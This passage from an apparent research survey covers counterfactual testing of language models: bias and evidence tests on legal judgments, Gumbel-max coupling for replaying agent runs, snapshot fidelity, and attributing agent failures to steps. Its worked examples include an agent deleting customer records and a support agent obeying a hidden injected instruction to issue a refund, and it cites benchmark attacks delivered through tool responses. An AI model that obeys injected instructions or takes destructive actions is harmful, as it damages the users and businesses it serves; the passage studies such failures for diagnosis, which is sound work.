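Wang and colleagues compared PROSE with lowering every margin by the same amount, which they chose to correct the same share of unsupported verdicts. The uniform reduction overturned 17.5% of Qwen's sound guilty verdicts, while PROSE overturned 8.5%. Within a pair, though, PROSE was not very selective. It lowered the median margin by 0.51 for the unsupported charge and by 0.47 for the supported one.

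Ordinary training on the same pairs seemed to work much better. Among the pairs for which Qwen had originally returned two guilty verdicts, the trained model got both verdicts right 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues then varied the amount of evidence in 1,150 cases. The table shows how often each version of Qwen ruled that the charge was established.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accusation only | Some of the facts | All the facts |
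|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Every margin lowered equally | 0.2 | 34.8 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| PROSE | 10.3 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

In the first column, the model saw only a sentence naming the charge. The original model convicted almost every time, and the model with ordinary training always did. A likely reason is that training had taught it to look for facts that clear a defendant, such as self-defence, and to convict when it found none. A criminal court should instead acquit when the prosecution's evidence is missing.

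PROSE handled bare accusations far better, but it also rejected 14% of fully supported charges. It did less well on cases from two other collections, where Qwen still convicted in 46% and 50% of the cases with insufficient evidence.

### Can an editor change only the defendant's sex?

Personal attributes are usually immaterial to guilt and sentence. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) altered 65 attributes one at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions. Some were personal, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, and others were procedural, such as the level of the court or whether it broadcast the trial. The researchers left out crimes where an attribute is legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

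Hu and colleagues tested 16 models. At the lowest randomness setting, changing an attribute changed the outcome in about one judgment in six on average. Some of this is probably noise, because models can give different answers to identical prompts even at that setting. To separate bias from noise, they checked whether changing an attribute consistently made sentences longer or shorter. With 96 attribute values and a 10% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about ten apparent biases per model. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at this setting had more than chance could plausibly explain.

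Where the defendant's sex had a significant effect, the models generally treated women more leniently. Registration as a rural resident tended to lengthen the sentence. Researchers have found both patterns among human judges. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones also tended to be the most biased, so they may be more accurate partly because they have learned judges' biases. Even so, the models were not very accurate, with an average error of nearly 65 months.

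These tests assume that an editor can change a defendant's sex and nothing else. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender, the US Supreme Court split over what to hold fixed when changing a worker's sex. The majority compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, it has treated him differently because of his sex. Justice Alito objected in dissent that this comparison also changes sexual orientation, because the woman is heterosexual and the man isn't. Keeping orientation fixed would mean comparing him with a woman attracted to women, and the employer would fire her too.

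Edited case files have the same problem. If a male defendant has a wife, changing "male" to "female" produces a marriage that mainland Chinese law doesn't recognise. Also changing "wife" to "husband" avoids this but alters a second fact.

People also disagree about how much should change along with a person's sex. Swapping a word leaves the defendant's job, income and criminal record as they were. Under a standard called counterfactual fairness, the decision has to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to the other group, including any effects on the rest of their life. In symbols,

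P(D<sub>a</sub> = d | A = a, X = x) = P(D<sub>a′</sub> = d | A = a, X = x)

where A is the person's group, X is everything else on record, and D<sub>a′</sub> is the decision after an intervention that sets the group to a′.

Suppose police search men more often than women, so men receive more convictions for the same behaviour. A model that ignores the word "male" but adds a year to the sentence for each earlier conviction passes the word-swap test. It fails counterfactual fairness, because the same defendant would have had a shorter record as a woman.

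The earlier objection about variables that nobody can manipulate applies to counterfactual fairness too, since it isn't clear what life this defendant would have led as a woman. The word-swap test avoids this difficulty because it checks only whether the words in the file affect the model's output. If the swap changes only the intended trait, a failure is good evidence of unfair treatment, but a model that passes may still pick up bias from other facts.

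### Can models argue a case?

A lawyer has to justify a result as well as predict it. *LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reasoning on 1,000 Chinese tort cases, civil claims for harm such as injuries from traffic accidents or defective products. Given the facts and the plaintiff's claims, a model had to identify the parties, the type of dispute and the relevant statutes, then work out liability, damages and the judgment.

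GPT-4o scored 97% for identifying plaintiffs but only 10% for statutes, 18% for liability and 20% for damages. Prompts that set out the steps helped every model. With these prompts, DeepSeek-R1 did best, scoring 44% for statutes, 42% for liability and 38% for damages.

Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because the correct answers are what the court decided, and two reasonable judges might divide the blame for an accident differently. LexChain also leaves the facts of each case unaltered, so a model could gain marks by learning what courts usually award after a traffic accident, without responding to what was unusual about a particular case.

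*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) used US court opinions to test whether AI agents could construct legal reasoning for either side of a dispute. More than 60% of frontier models' outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. An irrelevant citation may mean that the model relied on a precedent without noticing a material difference from the case it was analyzing. But one invalid argument doesn't necessarily make the conclusion wrong, and these percentages don't show how often it did.

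Legal arguments are hard to grade because there are usually several good ones. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) turns court judgments into trees that set out each side's arguments and the court's conclusions. The dataset has 24,000 examples. A grader can use a tree to check whether a model addressed the points the parties disputed, which can't be done by comparing final verdicts.

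The quality of the advocacy can also affect an AI judge's decision. Legal Futures describes a contest in which one model prosecuted, another defended and a third decided, using evidence from real cases in England and Wales, Ireland and the United States. Across 20 systems, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven contests. Some of this influence is proper, since a good advocate points out material facts a judge might otherwise miss. But if the stronger model tends to win whichever side it is on, the facts have too little effect on the result.

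### Beyond Chinese criminal law

Results from Chinese criminal cases are a useful warning for other legal systems, but the error rates may differ elsewhere. *Which Changes Matter?* grades answers by article number, which works because the offences are in a single code. In common-law countries, many of the relevant rules come from precedents, and LexGuard can't yet handle case law or deliberately vague standards such as "reasonable care".

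The tendency to convict may also be partly specific to China. Chinese courts acquit very few defendants, so a model that has read many of their judgments could learn that an accusation nearly always ends in a conviction. It might not favour the claimant in the same way in civil cases, where claimants often lose. LexChain doesn't settle this, because it measures how well a model analyses a tort case, not whether its answer changes when a material fact changes.

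Sensitivity to irrelevant details probably does carry over. When Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated their phrase-hiding test on English-language material, including cases from the European Court of Human Rights, more than half of the effects were again unreliable. In the contest between AI advocates, something other than the evidence influenced decisions in cases from three common-law jurisdictions.

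None of these English-language tests uses matched pairs that differ in one material fact, so they can't show how often a model would keep an unsupported guilty verdict in an American or English case. Researchers could build such pairs, but lawyers would have to agree that each edit changes the legal outcome. Agreement should be fairly easy to reach when the edit changes a defendant's age, but much harder when it changes a fact that no court has ruled on.

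## Re-running an agent with one thing changed

After an agent deletes a company's customer records, an investigator can restore the database, give the agent a clearer instruction and run it again. If the records survive this time, the cause may be the clearer instruction, a different random choice by the agent or a different response from a tool. To find out what would have happened in the original run with the clearer instruction, the investigator has to hold fixed everything the instruction wouldn't have affected, including any randomness in the agent and its tools.

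### A decision made at 60%

Suppose the outcome depends only on whether the agent decides to delete the records. Under the original instruction, it had a 60% chance of deciding to delete them, and it did. Under the clearer instruction, the chance would have been 50%, so if we re-run the agent with that instruction and fresh randomness, it will decide to delete them half the time.

Programs often make a yes-or-no decision by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and deciding yes if it is below the probability of yes. Suppose that probability was 0.6 in the original run and is 0.5 in the altered run. If the agent originally decided yes, its number was below 0.6. An altered run that reuses the number also decides yes if the number is below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The original decision is evidence about the number drawn, as in the abduction step of Pearl's method,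 and an investigator who draws a new number discards that evidence.

However, the 83% depends on how the program uses the number. Under the clearer instruction, it could instead decide yes when the number is 0.5 or *higher*. It would still decide yes half the time, but only numbers between 0.5 and 0.6 would lead to yes in both runs. The probability would then be 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

A coupling is a rule for carrying randomness over from one run to another. As the investigator runs the agent more times, the results will approach 60% under one instruction and 50% under the other. Both couplings fit those figures, so more runs cannot distinguish between them. The two coin models of a medical treatment had the same problem.

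### Gumbel-max coupling

A language model makes a random choice for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The network gives each possible token a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler with an explicit coupling. For each token t, it draws a random number g<sub>t</sub>, adds the logarithm of the token's probability p<sub>t</sub>, and picks the token with the highest total:

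next token = argmax<sub>t</sub> (log p<sub>t</sub> + g<sub>t</sub>)

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token according to its probability. To generate the counterfactual text, the sampler reuses the random numbers with the new probabilities.

In the example, suppose the random numbers were 0.3 for yes and 0.5 for no. With the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are −0.21 for yes and −0.42 for no, so the agent decides yes. With probabilities of 0.5 each, the totals are −0.39 and −0.19, so it decides no. An investigator who saved the random numbers can therefore tell that the agent would have decided no in this run. If the investigator knows only that the agent decided yes, the chance that it would still have decided yes is again 83%, because with two options this method gives the same result as keeping the single draw.

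With more options, the method has a property called counterfactual stability, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag defined in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Token j can replace the original token i only if

p′<sub>j</sub>/p<sub>j</sub> > p′<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>

where p′ is a probability after the change. In other words, the new token must have gained more, in proportion, than the original one. They proved that for yes-or-no outcomes this implies monotonicity, which here means that an instruction that makes deletion less likely never causes one.

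If an investigator changes a word halfway through a text and restarts the random number generator from the same seed, the next word gets the number originally used for the first word. To reuse the original numbers in the right places, Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's state at every token. When nobody has saved it, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer random numbers that could have produced the observed text.

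Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches a treasure island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random numbers, but when they reused the original ones, it stayed the same until the captain sighted the island. Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. With the random numbers reused in this way, changing the name changed the ending from sad to happy. This doesn't mean that captains called Maeve usually have happy endings, since a small shift in probabilities can change one word, which can then change everything after it.

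*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model originally produced. This can be a mistake if the change gives that token a new meaning. Suppose an agent answers "A" when A means "keep the records", and the altered prompt reverses the options so that A means "delete". The token-level method still favours "A".

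### Does the original run matter at all?

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that none of this is necessary, because one can find out what a model might have produced from a different prompt by running it on that prompt. In the deletion example, the answer is 50%.

The argument uses the theory from Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In these models, the causes of a variable determine only the probabilities of its values, and no hidden background factor settles the result. What happened in the actual case shows what those exact causes produced on that occasion, and nothing about what different causes would have produced. Each token a language model generates depends on the whole prompt and all the tokens before it. If the prompt changes, every later token has different causes, so the original output is no longer evidence about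 any of them. For an actual prompt x, an actual output y and a different prompt x\*, this gives

P(output would have been y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

This works for any commercial model because it requires no access to the sampler. Beckers also objects that using a computer's actual random numbers makes counterfactuals depend on irrelevant details. If a program seeds its generator from the clock, what it would have written given another prompt could depend on the day it ran.

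Gumbel-max coupling can also shift probabilities in ways that stability alone doesn't require. In one of Beckers's examples, a model produces 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it produces 1. A different input would have made the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6, but Gumbel-max changes these to 0.35, 0 and 0.65. Other couplings that satisfy stability would give different figures. Beckers's framework can impose stability directly by ruling out the unstable outputs. But stability favours outputs close to the original, so it doesn't help anyone looking for small changes to a prompt that would have produced a very different output.

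The simple approach also has an awkward consequence. Suppose that replacing a comma in the instruction leaves the probability of deletion at exactly 60%. On Beckers's account, there is still a 40% chance that the agent would have kept the records if the comma had been replaced. With Gumbel-max coupling, it would certainly have deleted them. The second answer matches how most people judge a declined bet, where they hold the coin toss fixed. A defender of Beckers's account can reply that if the choice was truly random, there is no fact about how it would have gone with the comma replaced.

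No experiment can settle this disagreement, but it affects only claims about a single run. On either account, the clearer instruction lowers the deletion rate from 60% to 50%, which is what a company needs to know when choosing an instruction for future use. An investigator who claims that this particular deletion would probably have happened anyway should state which coupling the claim assumes.

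Coupling is also useful for estimating averages, because it removes some of the differences that are due to luck. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing randomness between models can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them on benchmarks. The same idea applies to an agent's surroundings. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) calculates one agent's contribution to fighting a simulated fire as

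R(P; k) − R(P<sub>−i</sub>; k)

where R is the team's reward, P is everything the agents placed on the map, P<sub>−i</sub> leaves out agent i's placements, and k is the random behaviour of the fire. Because k is the same in both terms, a lucky change in the fire doesn't count as the agent's achievement.

### A different instruction to a phone network

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies coupling to an agent that controls a 5G network. An operator writes an instruction, such as a request to serve eight users for ten seconds. The agent, built on Llama 3 8B, turns the instruction into a configuration, the network runs, and the agent reports on speeds and delays. The operator then asks what the report would have been if the instruction had been different.

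The answer depends on randomness in both the agent and the radio network. The agent's random numbers are on record because it uses the Gumbel-max sampler. Nobody records every fluctuation in a radio signal, so Farzaneh and colleagues train a neural network to infer these fluctuations from the configuration and the measured performance. They put the inferred values into a simulator, run it with the configuration the agent would have chosen, and have the agent write a new report.

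The table shows the average error in the predicted network performance over 100 test cases, compared with two ways of starting afresh.

| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original luck, use the simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Run the real system again | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Run the simulator again | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A simplified simulator with the right random outcomes did better than the real system with new ones. GPT-4 also compared the three reports with the correct one, and chose the coupled method's report as the closest match in 92% of cases and the real system's in 8%.

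These results depend on what counted as correct. The "real" network was a detailed emulator, and the correct answer was whatever it produced when run on the new instruction with the same random seed. This definition favours a method that tries to recover the random conditions of the original run. It is reasonable if the operator is asking about those particular ten seconds, but on Beckers's view a fresh run would be an equally good answer.

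The system's guess about the chance conditions in the original run may also be wrong, so it can generate several reports from different guesses. Farzaneh and colleagues used 150 cases with known answers to decide which reports to keep and when to stop generating them. On average across similar cases, the resulting sets include an acceptable report as often as the operator specifies. An operator of a physical network would have trouble obtaining those known answers, because nobody can recreate the exact radio conditions of a past run.

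### Snapshots that left out the luck

Investigators usually restore an agent's surroundings from a snapshot, a saved copy of its files, databases and other data. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether a run restored in this way continues as the original did. They used 24 saved states from AgentCE-Bench, a test environment in which tool calls can fail at random. A script replaced the language model, supplying the correct answers and retrying any tool call that failed, so every difference between runs came from the surroundings.

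Each snapshot was restored five times, and every copy matched the original byte for byte. The five copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 states. But they behaved differently from the live run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed.

The cause was the random number generator that decided which tool calls failed. If the live run had used 40 random numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next tool call would use the 41st. The snapshot didn't record that position, so all five restored copies started again from the beginning of the sequence and agreed with one another. They differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, compared with about 45% and 84% expected if their random numbers had been independent of the live run's. Restoring the snapshot therefore preserved little or none of the original luck.

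Saving the random number generator's position along with the snapshot removed every difference. Replaying all the recorded steps from the start with the same seed also worked, because it drew the random numbers in the same order.

The final scores didn't reveal the problem. They matched in all 24 states at both failure rates, even though the runs took different steps, because the script retried each call until it succeeded. A language model might instead respond to a failed call by trying another tool or giving up, which could change the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure this, so their experiment shows that a snapshot can fail unnoticed, but not how often the failure would mislead someone investigating a real agent.

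Saving the position in the random number sequence makes an *unchanged* replay exact, but a changed run can still use different random numbers for the same events. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulations of epidemics. If a vaccine changes who becomes infected, later events receive different random numbers, even if the vaccine has nothing to do with them. In the same way, one extra tool call by an agent would change the random numbers used in every later call. The paper's solution is to tie each random number to a particular event instead of a position in the sequence. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that sharing randomness is hard once two runs of a language model have diverged, since there may be no matching event.

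### Which differences count?

How an investigator should check a replay depends on what they want to do next. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, by running the agent's recorded code again without calling the model. With the reconstructed settings, 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test verdict. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 replays matched.

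Most of the difference was harmless text about when logins expired. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and verdicts, the counts were 66 and 70. The remaining gap of four came from real differences in stored data, although the outputs and verdicts matched.

Two replays of the same run passed even the strictest check but behaved differently when new steps were added. The agent had logged in 20 times during the run. The first replay method produced 20 different login tokens, the codes that prove a user is logged in, while the second produced the same token every time. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to add a playlist with the earliest token. The attempt succeeded in the first replay and failed in the second, where logging out had cancelled the only token. An investigator asking what would have happened if the agent had logged out at that point could get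 either answer from a replay that had passed every check.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that when recorded tool responses are replayed, an altered agent may make a call that the original never made, and the recording will contain no response to it. The investigator then needs a rule for handling such calls or a working copy of the tool.

### Exact replay and repeated runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards for a replay. An exact replay repeats the original continuation bit for bit when nothing has changed, and is needed to support a claim that a particular run would have ended differently. A distributional replay only has to produce the same outcomes at the same rates, which is enough to support a claim about how often runs from a given point would succeed.

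Exact replay is often impossible with a model hosted on a provider's computers. Shah explains that rounding errors vary with how many requests the computer processes together, so outputs can differ even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four responses are a small sample, but the problem also appears in larger tests. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs by teams of agents at temperature 0, and the same failure occurred only 68% of the time. When they replayed the recorded responses up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there, it occurred 81% of the time.

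One success after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change helped. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They restore the state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action, and let it continue five times. They also put the *original* action back and let the agent continue five times from there. The effect of the change is

success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

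If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and three of five with the old one, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points, not 80. Five runs give only a rough estimate for one case, but averaging over many cases gives a more precise estimate of the average effect.

More runs can't correct a faulty restoration, however. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging doesn't generally remove a systematic shift in the outcomes. If a website the agent used has since changed, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves on the new website rather than the original.

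Attaching a new ending to an old run is also risky when the replay isn't exact. After a connection error interrupted one simulation in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), the researchers reran it with matching seeds, and the part that had already finished came out differently. They used the whole new run instead of joining its ending to the old beginning.

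### Rewriting what the agent has seen

An investigator may also want to know whether something in the agent's history, such as an earlier mistake or a misleading message, caused it to misbehave. Reading the transcripts isn't enough to tell, because patterns in them may reflect how the tasks were designed. In ActBench, a collection of agent runs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, 85% of unsafe actions occurred in runs where the attack came through a response from an online service. The benchmark's designers had also put the attack there in 85% of the tasks that could be classified, so the figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such attacks.

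Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the agent's surroundings, changing only the history it sees, and letting it continue. They describe four kinds of change:

- *Healed history* corrects earlier errors in the record.
- A *provenance swap* keeps the words the same but attributes them to someone else, such as the user instead of the agent.
- A *placebo history* has the same length but harmless or idealised content, to check whether length alone is the problem.
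- *Counterfactual injection* adds an error, an outdated value or a summary that wasn't there before.

Earlier experiments suggest that such changes can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which models saw the same false claim presented either as their own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it wasn't presented as their own thought. That experiment used single claims in short mathematics and logic problems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed a larger test with working agents but haven't run it.

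Changing only the history measures the direct effect of what the agent reads, with the world held fixed. Chatzi and colleagues distinguished direct and total effects in a similar way when they had a language model invent people and then changed each person's sex. They measured the direct effect on income by keeping the person's other details, including occupation, fixed. To measure the total effect, they let the details that came after sex in the description change too.

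Editing an agent's history does not undo the effects of its actions. Suppose the agent deleted the customer records at step 5 and then sent customers the wrong invoices at step 20. If an investigator edited the history at step 20 to remove the deletion, the records would still be missing, and the agent would be working from a history that contradicted the database. Its behaviour then might be poor evidence of what it would have done if it had never deleted anything. To measure the total effect of the deletion, the investigator has to go back to step 5, prevent it there, and let both the database and the history develop from that point.

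## Finding the step that caused an agent's failure

An investigator who can restore any point in a failed run still has to decide which one to restore. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied average 66 steps, most of them harmless. Finding the agent or step responsible for a failure is called failure attribution. Researchers have tried to do it by reading the transcript and by changing a step and rerunning the agent.

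### The earliest correction that would have worked

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ<sub>t</sub> be the same run with a correct action in place of the mistake at step t. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sub>t</sub>) = 0

If several steps qualify, the decisive step is the earliest. This is the but-for test, applied to each mistake in turn.

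Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the harm, but correcting the earlier decision to pay would have prevented it.

Which step counts as decisive can depend on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that the later actions are correct too, so the first real mistake nearly always qualifies, even if the agent could have recovered from it. If the same agent continues on its own instead, it may go wrong again. Suppose it misreads the refund policy at step 5 and makes an arithmetic error at step 20, and either mistake alone would make the refund wrong. Correcting only one leaves the refund wrong, so neither is decisive, which is another case of overdetermination.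 When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the one that reduces the failure most, but that doesn't help if neither correction changes the result.

### Reading the transcript

Zhang and colleagues also introduced Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

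The researchers then had language models read the transcripts. The models either read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of the fairly short runs from algorithm-generated systems. On the longer runs from Magentic-One, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 39%. Judging by the percentages, they tested only 28 of the longer runs, so one run changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

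A small model's internal activity may also contain more information about which step caused a failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. The best classifier found the labelled step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14%. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so part of their advantage may come from learning where annotators tend to place mistakes.

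*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, uses deliberately inserted errors, so annotators don't have to find them. Its builders replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert an error, and let the run continue. They keep the run only if it now fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The benchmark has 12,326 of these failures, covering 15 agent frameworks, 18 kinds of error, and tasks involving text, images and video.

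*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods on both benchmarks. Its own method, also called DeFA, maps which steps used the results of earlier ones and traces errors along those links. In one run, an agent retrieved film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method, using the model GLM-5.2, named the right step. The Who&When Pro results cover 300 text-based runs.

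| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 17.9 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 69.0 |
| Repeated halving | 31.5 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 80.3 |

Reading the whole transcript at once is nearly four times as accurate on Who&When Pro. Cleaner labels are probably one reason, and the scoring rules accept more than one answer for some runs. But errors inserted into successful runs may be easier to spot than errors agents make on their own, so accuracy on ordinary failures could be much lower than 80%.

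An inserted error isn't necessarily the cause of the failure, either. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. If the agents in Who&When Pro were this unstable, some of its runs would have failed even without the inserted error.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't show what caused the failure. Software between the model and a tool can alter a command, for example by removing quotation marks, while the log shows only what the model wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures, many of which had causes of this kind. A language model that read the transcripts attributed 97 of the failures to the agent's model.

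Some methods use a language model to simulate the counterfactual. In Wang and colleagues' method, a model writes a corrected version of the failed run, replaces the first few steps of the original with the corrected ones, and predicts the outcome. This improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8 percentage points over earlier methods. But the later steps were responses to the original early steps, so no agent may ever produce the combined run.

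### Always naming the last step

High accuracy can also come from a rule that ignores the content of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined failures by customer-service agents in τ-bench, a simulated airline and shop. On three sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step as the cause was right 67–96% of the time, more often than any other method they tried.

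The rule works because most of these agents gave up while the task was still possible, either by handing the customer to a human or by stopping. By convention, the label then goes on the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agents' changes to the database to find the earliest one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) included such a change, and on those failures the last-step rule did little better than chance. The same model made such a change in 2% of its failures on shop tasks and 36% on airline tasks. For GPT-4.1 in a newer telecom test, the share was 87%.

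The give-up labels may be correct, since giving up was a but-for cause of the failure if the agent would have succeeded by continuing. But a high score on these labels doesn't show that a method can diagnose failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. Some early results fall below that baseline. On Magentic-One's runs in Who&When, the last-step rule scores 12%, while the best method in the original study scored 8.8%.

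### More than one valid answer

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. In the study, three experts independently marked the mistaken steps in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames a different step from one who thinks it was fine to start by writing code.

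MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, keeps every expert's answer and ranks steps by how many experts marked them. The researchers found that models could recover many of these answers when sampled several times, and they conclude that models seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

This is probably only part of the explanation. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of those runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 named the labelled step in only 7% of the uncertain cases, compared with 53% of the others. Doubtful labels lowered its score, but it still missed nearly half of the clearer cases.

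Re-running an agent can also show that more than one correction works. In one run from Canale and Soulis, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. When the agent sent a better email at step 43, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. When it was made to look up a particular order at step 34, three of five succeeded, compared with none with the original action. The earliest-step rule favours step 34, although the correction at step 43 was more reliable. The rule is a convention for choosing one cause, and other steps may also have been causes.

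### Letting the agent decide again

With Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, an investigator tests each step by running the agent again:

1. Keep every action before the chosen step as it was.
2. Let the agent decide again at that step, with the same model and instructions.
3. Let it continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original result, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
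5. After testing all the steps, choose the latest one whose interval excludes zero.

Suppose the support agent decides to pay 60% of the time after reading the hidden instruction, and always carries out its decision. Rerunning the agent from that decision lowers the probability of the bad outcome by 40 percentage points, from 100% in the original run to 60%. Rerunning it from the order lookup has the same effect, because the agent has to decide again. Rerunning it from the refund has no effect, because the agent has already decided.

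The size of the effect therefore can't distinguish the lookup from the decision, so the rule selects the latest step with an effect. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, and here it is the decision to pay.

The point of commitment isn't always the same as Who&When's decisive step. Suppose an agent misreads a policy at step 5 but has a 20% chance of noticing the mistake when it checks its work at step 30. The decisive step is step 5, the earliest point where a correction would have averted the failure, and the point of commitment is step 30, the last step that affects the outcome. A developer might want to know both in order to improve how the agent reads policies and how it checks its work. With more runs, the investigator can detect smaller chances of recovery, so they may place the point of commitment even later.

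Having the agent decide again also won't reveal a mistake it makes every time. If it always misreads a certain table, each new attempt will contain the same error, and the step will seem to have no effect. The investigator then has to force a different action. Causal Agent Replay allows this, and can also change a tool's response, the agent's history or the model itself.

### When two steps fail together

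Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if one agent approves it and a second agent then fails to catch the mistake. In this run, both steps failed. Each time the agents repeat a step, it fails with probability 0.3, independently of the other step.

If the second agent's failure stays in place and the first agent decides again, the probability of a wrong refund falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Reversing the roles gives the same effect, so the two effects add up to 1.4. But if both agents decide again, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. The separate effects add up to more than the total effect because correcting either step is enough to prevent the wrong refund.

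These figures assume that the investigator can hold the other step fixed. In Causal Agent Replay's ordinary single-step test, rerunning the first step also reruns the second, so the effects would be 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second.

Shah divides the total using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Let v(S) be the probability of a wrong refund when the steps in S keep their original failures and the agents repeat the rest. Then v is 0.09 with neither failure kept, 0.3 with one and 1 with both. The first step's Shapley value is the average amount that keeping its failure adds, whether the investigator restores it before or after the second step's failure:

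φ<sub>1</sub> = ½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The second step gets the same value, and together they make up the total effect of 0.91.

In a simulation of this case, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant one. In another simulation, where only the middle of three steps mattered, it correctly identified that step. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models like these, where the causes were known in advance. The tests show that the calculations work, but they don't show whether the method can find the cause of a real agent's failure.

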